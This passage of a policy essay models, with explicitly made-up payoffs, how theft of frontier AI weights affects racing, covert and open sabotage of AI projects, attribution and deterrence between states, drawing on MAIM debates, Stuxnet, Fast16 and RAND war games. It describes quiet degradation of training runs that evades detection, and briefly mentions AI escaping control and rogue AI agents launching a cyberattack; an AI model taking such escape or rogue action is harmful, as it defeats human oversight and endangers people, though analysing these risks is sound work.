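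A follower that depends on copying can catch up with the leader, but it needs its own research to overtake. In the example, that research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace when the two have equally good models, so the leader can slow down a great deal without losing its place. This is encouraging for people who would tolerate theft, though a stolen research model might also speed up the thief's own research and make overtaking easier.

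Gan treats better security as a reduction in leakage. Halving the leakage gives the leader about three more months before the follower catches up. If the leader pauses for 12 months either way, this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 29% to 25%. If the leader also uses the extra time to pause for longer, the chance falls to 18%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the longer pause, which better security makes possible but doesn't guarantee, so a leader that secured its weights and kept racing would get little of it.

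### From a faster race to a strike

If the race speeds up, both sides have less time to find an alternative to attacking. Suppose the laggard puts its chance of being dominated at 0.25, and this rises by one percentage point with each month's worth of research, at the normal pace, that the leader completes. In the earlier example, the laggard struck once that chance passed 0.4. Reaching 0.4 would take 15 months at the normal pace, but only three if the leader were doing research five times as fast.

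Faster progress also makes an attack more rewarding. If sabotage halts the leader's project for three months, the leader loses three months of progress at the normal pace, but 15 months' worth at five times that pace. The laggard might therefore see its best opportunity and its greatest danger at the same time. A leader that feared being overtaken by a fast-moving laggard would be in the same position.

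A rival's carelessness gives a state another reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI to avoid falling behind a rival. A state that saw its rival taking such a risk might attack even if it did not fear being dominated, because an AI that escaped control could destroy both countries.

Safety research and diplomacy would suffer as well. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Legislation and negotiation can't speed up in the same way. A race also encourages secrecy, so governments would know less about each other and have less time to find out more.

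In Gan's model, an arms-control agreement also depends on time, because both countries agree to pause and each must be able to notice and answer a secret restart before it is too late. With the payoffs in the main example, the agreement works only if each side has at least 6.9 months to respond. Each side starts with 12 months, but a secret restart would succeed sooner as both countries install more chips, so the agreement stops working after about 19 months.

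Theft would shorten that window by narrowing the gap. In a simplified version of the model, in which research doesn't accelerate, the window lasts about eight months if the gap is cut to half its width and about five if it is cut to a quarter. Cutting the gap to half would leave an agreement possible at first, but cutting it to a quarter would rule one out unless monitoring became cheaper.

But equality can also help an agreement last. Gan varies the share of control that each country would expect if the agreement collapsed and both raced. If the leader expected 60%, the agreement would stop working after about three months, because the follower would be too tempted to cheat. If each expected half, it would last about 19 months. Theft could make those expectations more equal without giving the follower more chips. Whether theft helped or harmed an agreement would depend on which change was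 larger. The exact durations depend on invented payoffs.

### Early and late in the race

The two claims are easier to judge if we separate past thefts from future ones. A past theft narrows the lead, *G*. If both sides expect theft to be possible after someone wins, the enmity, *E*, is lower because the winner won't keep its monopoly. With made-up numbers, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives four cases.

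| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft so far, none expected | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| No theft so far, but the winner can't keep its monopoly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Theft has narrowed the lead, and the winner can't keep its monopoly | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Theft has narrowed the lead, but none is possible after a win | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

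The claim that theft slows the race is strongest in the second row. A government that hasn't yet committed to racing is still deciding whether winning is worth the cost and danger. If it expects rivals to copy whatever it builds, it has a reason to spend its money elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that no race between states was yet under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, so the expectation of theft could still have affected whether they chose to race. But the situation in the second row is hard to maintain, because spies who could steal the winning model could probably also steal earlier ones.

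The case in the last row becomes more likely once automated AI research is in sight. The next few months could decide who dominates, and a winner might be able to use its advantage before anyone had time to steal its model and get it running. The possibility of later theft would then do little to lower the stakes, while any earlier theft would still have narrowed the lead. Late hardening would have the same effect, since it would protect the next model after the laggard had already stolen the previous one. Even a leader that expected another theft might speed up, hoping to turn a short lead into a lasting one.

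At that stage, theft seems more likely to speed up the race than to slow it, provided the laggard has enough chips to be a real threat. If the laggard had only a seventh of the leader's computing power, as in the earlier example, a well-informed leader would have no reason to hurry.

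## Whether a rival shut out of theft would turn to sabotage, and could be punished for it

Critics of hardening fear that a laggard that can no longer steal models will start sabotaging them. Supporters reply that a leader could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, even though such threats do little to stop theft. Theft often goes unnoticed and unpunished, but sabotage does damage, which gives the victim a reason to look for the culprit and a better excuse for hitting back.

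This answer works only if a laggard that could no longer steal would turn to sabotage that the leader could notice, trace and punish.

### How good the leader has to be at catching saboteurs

In the earlier example, a strike was worth 0.30 to a laggard with no hope of stealing, on a scale where domination by the leader counts as a loss of 1. Punishment hurts the laggard only if the leader works out who attacked it, so the expected cost of striking is

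*c* = *a* × *r*

where *a* is the chance that the leader identifies the laggard as the attacker and *r* is how much the punishment would hurt. Suppose *r* is 0.5. If *a* is 0.4, the cost is 0.20 and sabotage pays. If *a* is 0.8, the cost is 0.40 and the laggard holds back. The turning point is an *a* of 0.6.

A laggard that expects to steal the leader's model weights has less to fear from the leader, so a strike is worth only 0.15 to it. A smaller chance of punishment would therefore deter it.

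| Chance of identification (*a*) | Cost of striking | Laggard that expects to steal | Laggard shut out of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | Sabotages | Sabotages |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | Holds back | Sabotages |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | Holds back | Holds back |

Hardening provokes sabotage only in the middle row. A leader that is bad at identifying saboteurs will suffer sabotage whether or not it tolerates theft, and one that is very good at it can harden safely. The leader also has to be willing to punish sabotage. If the laggard thought there was a 50% chance that the leader wouldn't punish it, *r* would fall to 0.25, and even an 80% chance of identification wouldn't deter the laggard.

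### Why governments punish spying less than destruction

State hackers have stolen valuable military technology from the United States and faced little punishment. Chinese spies took plans for the F-35 fighter from an American contractor, which helped China build a similar aircraft quickly and cheaply, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). In the early 2000s, investigators traced a campaign of intrusions into American computer systems, known as Titan Rain, to internet addresses in China. Experts suspected the Chinese government. But the culprits could also have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country framing China, as Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains. The United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate.

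Governments are restrained even when they know who did it. The SolarWinds hack, mentioned in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, began in 2019. Spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software and used it to enter American government agencies and companies. A security firm exposed the operation in December 2020, but the United States didn't formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021, when it imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. That punishment was mild for an operation of that size, so for spying, *r* is low as well as *a*.

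One reason is that every major power spies. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying during the Cold War, although botched missions sometimes nearly caused a dangerous escalation.

Governments talk about destructive attacks very differently from theft. In 2011 the Obama administration reserved the right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by any necessary means, including military ones. In 2018 the Trump administration said it might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers, which Baliga and colleagues describe as apparently the first time a state answered a cyber threat with direct military force. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nobody has taken down the American power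 grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response.

Attackers can still do damage that is too small to provoke much of a response. In July 2026, hackers affiliated with the Iranian government disabled a small British power plant for four days, according to nuclear-news' *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a ‘warning shot’* (2026). Within about a month, security officials described the attack as an Iranian warning, but a government source called the plant "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity. Few governments would risk a war over that, and a saboteur who delays an AI company's training by a week might expect similar restraint.

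### Where theft sits on the escalation ladder

Nobody knows whether a government would treat the theft of a frontier model as spying or as an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe ways to interfere with a rival's AI project. It starts with espionage, which means quietly collecting details of the project, and moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering with weights or training data, or degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks on datacentres come next, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. Copying the weights does no damage, so it looks more like espionage than sabotage, but it gives the thief the model itself rather than just details about it.

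In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay that criticises MAIM, a defender of MAIM calls stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" (an attack on a rival's AI project) because it narrows the gap in capability between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, but unlike sabotage it doesn't set the victim back.

If leaders accepted the commenter's view, they might punish theft as severely as sabotage. This would discourage theft without any hardening. But a laggard that expected the same punishment for either would pick whichever helped it more. A leader that wants its rival to steal rather than sabotage should therefore punish sabotage much more heavily. Governments roughly do this now, though by custom rather than by design.

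Sabotage ranges from slow interference that engineers may mistake for an ordinary failure to obvious attacks such as missile strikes. This table gives illustrative figures for a laggard that can't steal and estimates its chance of being dominated at 0.6.

| Kind of strike | Chance of success | Gain | *a* | *r* | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow degradation of training | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | Yes |
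| Open cyberattack on datacentres | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | No |
| Missiles | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | No |

The threat of punishment deters the open attacks but not slow degradation, the quiet one. Tolerating theft wouldn't prevent it either. Even if expected theft halved the laggard's fear of domination, the laggard would still gain 0.09 from slow degradation and lose only 0.06.

### How long sabotage can stay hidden

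The best-known act of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The centrifuges malfunctioned for more than a year while the Iranians, as Baliga and colleagues recount, blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or saboteurs inside Iran. European security researchers uncovered the worm in 2010 because it had spread to computers worldwide. Arthur (2013), in *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants*, reported that the security company Symantec had traced an early version to 2005, which made the operation older than previously known.

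By 2012, American newspapers were reporting that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Iranian hackers disrupted the websites of American banks that year, which many observers took for revenge, but Iran never imposed a punishment that came close to matching the damage Stuxnet did. The discovery of Stuxnet also hurt its makers in another way, because anyone can study a cyberweapon once it is found. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) describes the code as a blueprint that others could still follow.

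Fast16, a less famous program, went unexplained for much longer. It spread through networks and silently changed the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) relays the researchers' view that its effects could range from faulty research results to catastrophic damage to equipment. Attackers used it in 2005, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, but researchers worked out what it did only about two decades later, which is too late for punishment to be a deterrent. They suspect that the United States made it, and *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) reports that its likely purpose was to slow Iran's nuclear work.

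Fast16 is the more worrying precedent for AI, because training a model is also a very long calculation. Sabotage that leaves a model slightly worse than its makers hoped is harder to recognise than a broken centrifuge, because the shortfall may have any of many innocent causes, such as software bugs, failing chips or bad data.

But these cases are older and involve a victim with fewer resources. A leading AI company watches its training runs closely and could use its own models to look for tampering. A saboteur also has to keep going to make much difference. If the company had a 20% chance of discovering the operation each month, it would have about a 67% chance of discovering it within five months. Investigators might still be unable to identify the saboteur. If they could do so only half the time, *a* would be about one third.

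### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can sometimes lead to more attacks, so a leader's investment in detection could backfire. In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike a single defender, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then receives an imperfect signal, which stands for everything it can learn about the incident, such as where the attack came from and how its code was written.

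The defender wants to retaliate, but only against the guilty state. It gains *y* if it picks the right target and *y* − 1 if it picks the wrong one, so it retaliates only if the probability that it has the right target is at least 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it has to be at least 75% sure.

A state trying to identify sabotage can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet. It can see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic Party reported a Russian attempt on its voter database that turned out to be a test by hackers working for its Michigan branch. Or it can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for network intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

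False alarms weaken deterrence in a way that the simple formula for *c* leaves out. An attacker compares its gain with how much attacking *raises* its chance of being punished. If the leader might punish it anyway, it has less to lose by attacking. So the right value for the formula is

*a* = *chance of blame if guilty* − *chance of blame if nobody attacked*

Suppose the leader would blame the laggard 70% of the time after real sabotage, and the laggard would lose 0.5 if punished. With no false alarms, sabotage raises the laggard's expected loss by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is enough to deter a laggard that would gain 0.30. If the leader would also blame the laggard 20% of the time when nobody had attacked, sabotage raises the expected loss by only (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.25, and the laggard would gain by attacking. A leader that suspects China whenever a training run fails therefore gives China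 less reason to refrain from sabotage, because China may be punished even if it does nothing.

An aggressive attacker also makes it easier for other states to attack, because the defender suspects the aggressive one first. American officials say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Wolitzky told MIT News that concentrating on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake, since it lets other states attack without being punished. Hardening AI projects against theft would shut out Russia as well as China, so Russia might sabotage an American project expecting the United States to blame China. The United States might then punish China for an attack it did not commit.

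Baliga and colleagues show how better detection can backfire by imagining Iran defending itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran has to be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, but identifies enough other attacks that Israel attacks at only 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at only 50%. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking more often, which makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

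Identifying some attacks with certainty can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. An attack with the snippet is certainly North Korean. But an apparent attack from North Korean servers without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate for it. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

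An AI company could easily repeat Iran's mistake. Suppose it installed monitors that flagged every odd result in training but couldn't distinguish a bug from sabotage, or Chinese sabotage from Russian. The government would receive many more warnings and might trust them less. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. If engineers could quickly trace innocent failures to their causes, the remaining failures would be more suspicious.

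A defender also does better if it can commit to a policy before any attack. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds, in a related model, that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate, even if it can't attribute attacks perfectly. But a leader in AI that held back in unclear cases would leave most of the slow degradation of its training unpunished.

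Baliga and colleagues warn that having a mild punishment available for unclear cases can make matters worse, because a defender may be tempted to use it where it would otherwise have used a stronger one. They also assume in their model that the defender always benefits from punishing a state it knows to be guilty. This may be false against a nuclear power, because the leader might know who had sabotaged its project and still decide that retaliation was too dangerous.

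### Whether sabotage needs a known culprit

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage can keep the peace the way nuclear weapons did. An AI-enabled attack is much harder to attribute than a nuclear one, where the target can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or carry out an attack with no clear operator behind it. Wildeford and Delaney also think threats of retaliation could deter a state that is behind in AI from sabotage. The United States has threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a datacentre would be more dangerous still, so China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

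Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. A state retaliates with nuclear weapons to punish an attack that has already happened, but under MAIM it sabotages a project because it finds the project threatening. The leader has less reason to start a project it expects to lose, no matter who would sabotage it.

This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM needs attribution, but it doesn't help a leader that wants to punish sabotage. If anything, it suggests that a laggard could get what it wanted from sabotage while staying anonymous. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about attribution suggest the same. Their point about nuclear escalation supports the case for hardening, but it applies mainly to attacks open and destructive enough that the victim would know whom to blame.

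Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to send a message, which requires the victim to know who was behind it. They recommend that states escalate gradually, so that early interference shows a rival how unhappy they are and how much further they are willing to go. A training run that fails for no apparent reason doesn't show this, because the leader may mistake the sabotage for a bug, fix it and carry on, or may suspect the wrong country. A laggard that wants the leader to change course has to let it find out who was responsible, at least privately, and so risks punishment. Anonymity is therefore most useful to a laggard that only wants to delay the leader.

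The shared language of "maiming" also obscures how hard it can be for a victim to tell what an intruder intends. Arnold observes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. Spying is also hard to separate from sabotage, since an intruder who can read a company's files may also be able to alter them. A leader that finds a Chinese intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder came to watch, to copy or to destroy. It may therefore punish ordinary spying as an attack, or mistake a saboteur for a spy until the damage begins.

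Arnold mainly worries that each side will misjudge the other's progress. The United States might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for ordinary cloud computing for a push towards superintelligence, or miss a real breakthrough because it came from a better algorithm rather than a larger datacentre. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials even though the company did little to hide its work. Each side might also spread false information to make its own progress look slower than it is.

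Such errors affect which project a laggard would sabotage and when. A laggard with access to the leader's systems can wait until it sees a dangerous project and interfere with that one. Without access, it may attack a harmless project, or attack early because it can't be sure of noticing the dangerous one in time. Arnold adds that a leader who expects this may strike first.

### What hardening leaves a saboteur

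Hardening also makes covert sabotage more difficult, because a saboteur needs much of the same access as a thief. If level 5 security cut the chance that slow degradation would work from 0.3 to 0.05, the laggard's gain from it would drop from 0.18 to 0.03, less than the 0.06 it would lose by trying. With the other figures unchanged, an open cyberattack or a missile strike would still do the laggard more harm than good. The laggard would then be unable to steal and would have no form of sabotage worth trying.

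The supporters of hardening are therefore right in this example, though the reason is slightly different from their usual one. Threats alone push a saboteur towards quiet methods, which are the hardest to punish. Hardening makes those methods unreliable, which leaves mainly open attacks, and threats deter those well.

The threat of punishment could fail if the laggard became more afraid. If its estimate of the chance of being dominated rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the open cyberattack would gain it 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and lose it 0.40, so the threat would no longer deter it. Without quiet methods, it would then begin with an attack that the leader could hardly ignore. Hardening might therefore make sabotage less frequent but more dangerous when it happened.

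The leader could try to compensate by threatening a worse punishment. With an 80% chance of identification, *r* would have to exceed about 0.56 to outweigh a gain of 0.45. Wildeford and Delaney mention a strategy of promising massive retaliation for any attack on American AI, and call it risky. The commenter who defends MAIM calls the same threat "effective hardening", and considers it plausible but destabilising. The threat also may not deter a laggard much if it is nearly certain the leader will soon dominate it, because it then has little left to lose. The formula leaves this out. Punishment deters best when the laggard still expects a tolerable future if it holds back.

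Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather combine the threat with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and protect its own projects, and keep enough ways to retaliate that an attacker could never expect to escape punishment. Mazarr thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, and that MAIM reverses this by making a first strike the normal response to a threat. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. If Mazarr is right, missiles' chance of success is much lower than the 70% in the table, and even a frightened laggard would gain less from using them.

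Mazarr argues for calm partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, which would give investigators time to find a saboteur and governments time to respond. If automated AI research compressed years of progress into a few months, investigators who took as long as they did after SolarWinds might identify the saboteur only after the sabotage had achieved its purpose.

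## What war games and past preventive attacks show

Nobody can check these calculations against a real case because, as far as the public knows, no state has attacked a rival's frontier AI project for fear that the rival would gain a decisive advantage. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems close to doing so. Mazarr writes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model.

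The lack of known attacks on AI projects so far doesn't show that the opportunity to steal model weights prevents them. American AI companies have never had security that would reliably keep out the most capable states, so there is no period of strong security to compare with this one. Chinese leaders who see no great danger approaching would have little reason to attack even if theft were impossible. A victim may also have already mistaken sabotage for a bug.

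We might learn little about theft even from an open attack on datacentres, because the attack could be part of a war that AI didn't cause. Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or weaken its economy.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Governments have also considered such attacks and held back. American officials discussed attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, Soviet diplomats asked in 1969 how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, and the Clinton administration drew up plans in 1994 to bomb a North Korean reactor.

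No rival bombed the nuclear sites of any of today's nine nuclear-armed states while they were building their first weapon. Looking only at these states makes preventive attack seem rarer than it is, because attacks partly determined which states got nuclear weapons. Iraq or Syria might have them today if Israel had not bombed their reactors.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them, and each had only a few sites that mattered. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and large AI industries. If states choose their targets as they did in the nuclear age, open attacks between them should be even rarer.

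The Allies' attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War are a more worrying precedent. The Allies sent saboteurs and then bombers because they feared a German atomic bomb, and later learned that Germany had been far behind. Because they were already at war, attacking had few additional downsides, and an exaggerated fear was enough to justify it.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make open attacks harder to plan. Vaynman and Volpe (also in Kreps and colleagues) note that nuclear technology is specialised and its infrastructure is visible, whereas civilian and military AI are mixed together. Mazarr adds that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. A nuclear programme has a recognisable goal, the first bomb, and an attacker can try to act before its rival builds one.

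However, more may be at stake with AI, since a country with its first few bombs can deter an invasion but can't dominate a nuclear superpower. Some attacks on AI would also carry very little risk for the attacker. Mueller warns that good defences deter an attacker only if it has something to lose by attacking. Suppose a state that is behind in AI sees a 60% chance of being dominated, and the expected harm to itself from trying a cyberattack is only 1% as bad as being dominated. The attack would be worth trying if it had even a 2% chance of working.

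The nuclear record therefore probably exaggerates the danger of open attacks on AI and understates the danger of covert ones. It also gives little reason to expect leaders to judge well. Mueller observes that wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years, but that major wars usually result in large part from bad decisions by clever, reasonably well-informed leaders. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might plausibly feel the same desperation.

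### The case that AI won't bring easy victory

A state has much less reason to attack early if AI won't greatly change who would win a war later. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it probably won't. AGI could make better and faster military decisions than people, but Weisiger thinks both advantages would run into obstacles that already frustrate great powers.

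Being smarter helps less when an enemy is trying to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can advance along either of two roads, and the defender tosses a coin to choose which one to guard. The attacker will run into the defender half the time, no matter how clever it is. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. AGI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail. If AGI is like today's AI, it may also have odd weaknesses that an enemy could find and exploit.

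Speed might matter more, for instance if AGI directed drone swarms that overwhelmed local defences. But in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple nets. A system that gives one army a large advantage also becomes the other army's main target, and few systems survive long under modern firepower. An army that relied on AGI would therefore be limited by how fast it could replace its losses. Weisiger adds that many of the benefits of speed will be available well before AGI.

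Weisiger thinks AGI would be most likely to clearly outperform people at cyberattacks, although it could not reliably break into systems with no outside connection. Even an army that wins may not get what its government wants, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Fearon suggests in Kreps and colleagues that better hacking could even make war slightly less likely, because commanders who can't be sure their own systems are free of intruders will have less confidence in any complicated operation. This effect depends on both sides being about equally good at hacking. If one side could remove every intruder from its networks while disabling the other's communications, it could attack more easily, at least for a time.

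Mueller lists four things that AGI's advocates expect it to give a state: irresistible offensive power, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate an enemy's politics. Weisiger answers all of these except explosive growth. A state that could build factories many times faster than its rival could also replace its losses many times faster, so the limit on supply would mainly hurt the rival. Fearon answers that even an astonishing arms industry wouldn't let a state conquer or reliably coerce a nuclear-armed country like North Korea. The whole case therefore depends heavily on nuclear deterrence surviving.

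If Weisiger is right and governments know it, whether a rival can steal model weights hardly matters. Suppose both governments in the earlier examples halve their estimates of the chance that they will be dominated. Then neither attacks, whether or not the weights can be stolen. The laggard's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 even if it can't steal anything, which is below the 0.4 it needs to strike. The leader's estimate falls from 0.35 to 0.175 even if the laggard is sure to steal, which is below the leader's threshold of 0.25.

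Weisiger says that this depends on policymakers agreeing, and that military AI will be destabilising if leaders expect its effects sooner than they will come. Mueller advises a government with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do, but admits that Washington has little influence on this subject compared with companies that want investment. Vaynman and Volpe are more hopeful. They expect states to be unsure how large any lead is or how long it will last, and expect this uncertainty to discourage dramatic action.

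Mueller's own work suggests that the risk is worth taking seriously even if attacks are unlikely. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller still described as a serious danger to American security an all-out race in which states expect the first mover to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

### What officials and experts did in an imagined crisis

Beliefs about AGI also divided the players in exercises that RAND runs to see how the American government might react to a sudden advance. In the Day After AGI series, participants play the senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator acts as national security adviser, and the players discuss options their staffs have prepared, then recommend what the president should do. RAND has run hundreds of simulations of this general kind, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

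*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

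The players had to decide whether to believe the technical claims in both stories, and they disagreed about what it would mean for China to get AGI first. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by skipping its usual procedures. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but could make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

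These results fit Weisiger's and Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI drive the danger, but they are harder to apply to theft. Two Moonshots starts with a Chinese spending programme rather than a stolen model, so it can't show whether players who expected China to copy American models would have recommended a milder or more drastic response.

In Robot Insurgency, another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, rogue AI agents carry out a huge cyberattack, and players have to advise the president before the government knows who is responsible. RAND ran the scenario four times, and the players found that identifying who was behind the attack was key to shaping the international response. This supports the earlier point that a leader can't easily deter sabotage it can't trace, although real officials would have longer to investigate than the players' few hours.

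The exercises' main weakness for this dispute is that all the players advise the American president, while the scenario determines what China does. The exercises can test only what Washington might do, so they can't show whether China would turn to sabotage if it had just lost access to American models, as critics of hardening claim.

Each scenario has also been run only a few times. If players would recommend an attack in 30% of all games, six games in a row would still end without one about 12% of the time. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants for the Viral Uplift scenario, which is about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Ten is still a small sample, and the number of participants doesn't make up for it because players in the same game influence each other.

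*When the world's at stake*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, says that most war games described as analytic have too few control games and don't properly account for bias. The players' backgrounds are one source of bias. A former intelligence officer and an AI researcher might react very differently to the same stolen model, and with so few games it is hard to separate the effect of the stolen model from the effect of the players' backgrounds.

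### Adding theft to a game of sabotage

Mathematical models avoid some of these problems because their assumptions are explicit and anyone can change them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China with a series of games. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would gain from cooperating, which brings the most economic growth, but each does better by acting against the other, and Root finds that they end up sabotaging each other.

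Made-up payoffs show why. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does one point better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and each gets 1.

Root then adds weapons that an AGI breakthrough would make possible, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since countries that will meet again can usually punish a betrayal later. In the made-up game, if each country values the next round at 90% of the present one, the threat of endless sabotage in return is enough to keep both cooperating. But that threat means less if a betrayal might win the contest for good. Suppose that it has a chance *w* of doing so, after which the winner gets 4 in every round. Cooperation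 lasts only if

0.9 × (1 − *w*) > 1/3

which means that *w* has to be below about 63%.

However, if Root's model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that escapes control or the spread of powerful AI models, the two countries may have reason to cooperate on preventing that spread. Such cooperation would have to include limits on theft, because stealing weights spreads powerful models.

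Other models leave out attacks and focus on how fast countries develop AI. In one from RAND, the outcome depends on whether each country decides to accelerate its work on AGI, after weighing the benefits of being first against risks that include a great-power war.

To see what theft might change, we can add it to the made-up game of sabotage. In that game, a country that sabotages its rival gains 1, and the rival loses 3. Suppose that a thief gains 1.5 and the victim loses 2.

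| What each country can do besides cooperate | What both choose | Payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 1 |
| Sabotage or steal, but not both | Steal | 2.5 |
| Sabotage, steal or do both | Do both | 0.5 |

The second row is the critics' case against hardening. Each country steals because it gains more from theft than from sabotage, and both are better off than if theft were impossible. In the third row, each country steals and also sabotages, and both are worse off than they would be without theft. The argument for tolerating theft therefore holds only if theft replaces sabotage. This could happen if a state with a stolen model had so little left to fear that sabotage was no longer worthwhile. It might not happen if the access that spies used for theft also made sabotage easier.

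In at least one case, spying prepared the way for sabotage. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz before they could damage it. But they weren't trying to copy Iran's centrifuges, so the case doesn't show whether a state would attack a project it relied on stealing from.

### States that stole weapons technology

Mueller describes a strategy in which China would have good reason not to attack. It might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the results and put them to better use. China would then make spying a priority, and a preventive attack could be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company well enough to use it against them.

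In this case, if the laggard wrecked the leader's project, it could no longer copy the leader's next model. Suppose being able to copy it is worth 0.05 to the laggard in economic benefits alone. In the earlier example, the laggard's loss from a strike would rise from 0.2 to 0.25, so it would attack only if it put its chance of being dominated above 0.5 instead of 0.4. The effect is modest, and it would disappear if the laggard thought the leader would use the next model to dominate it.

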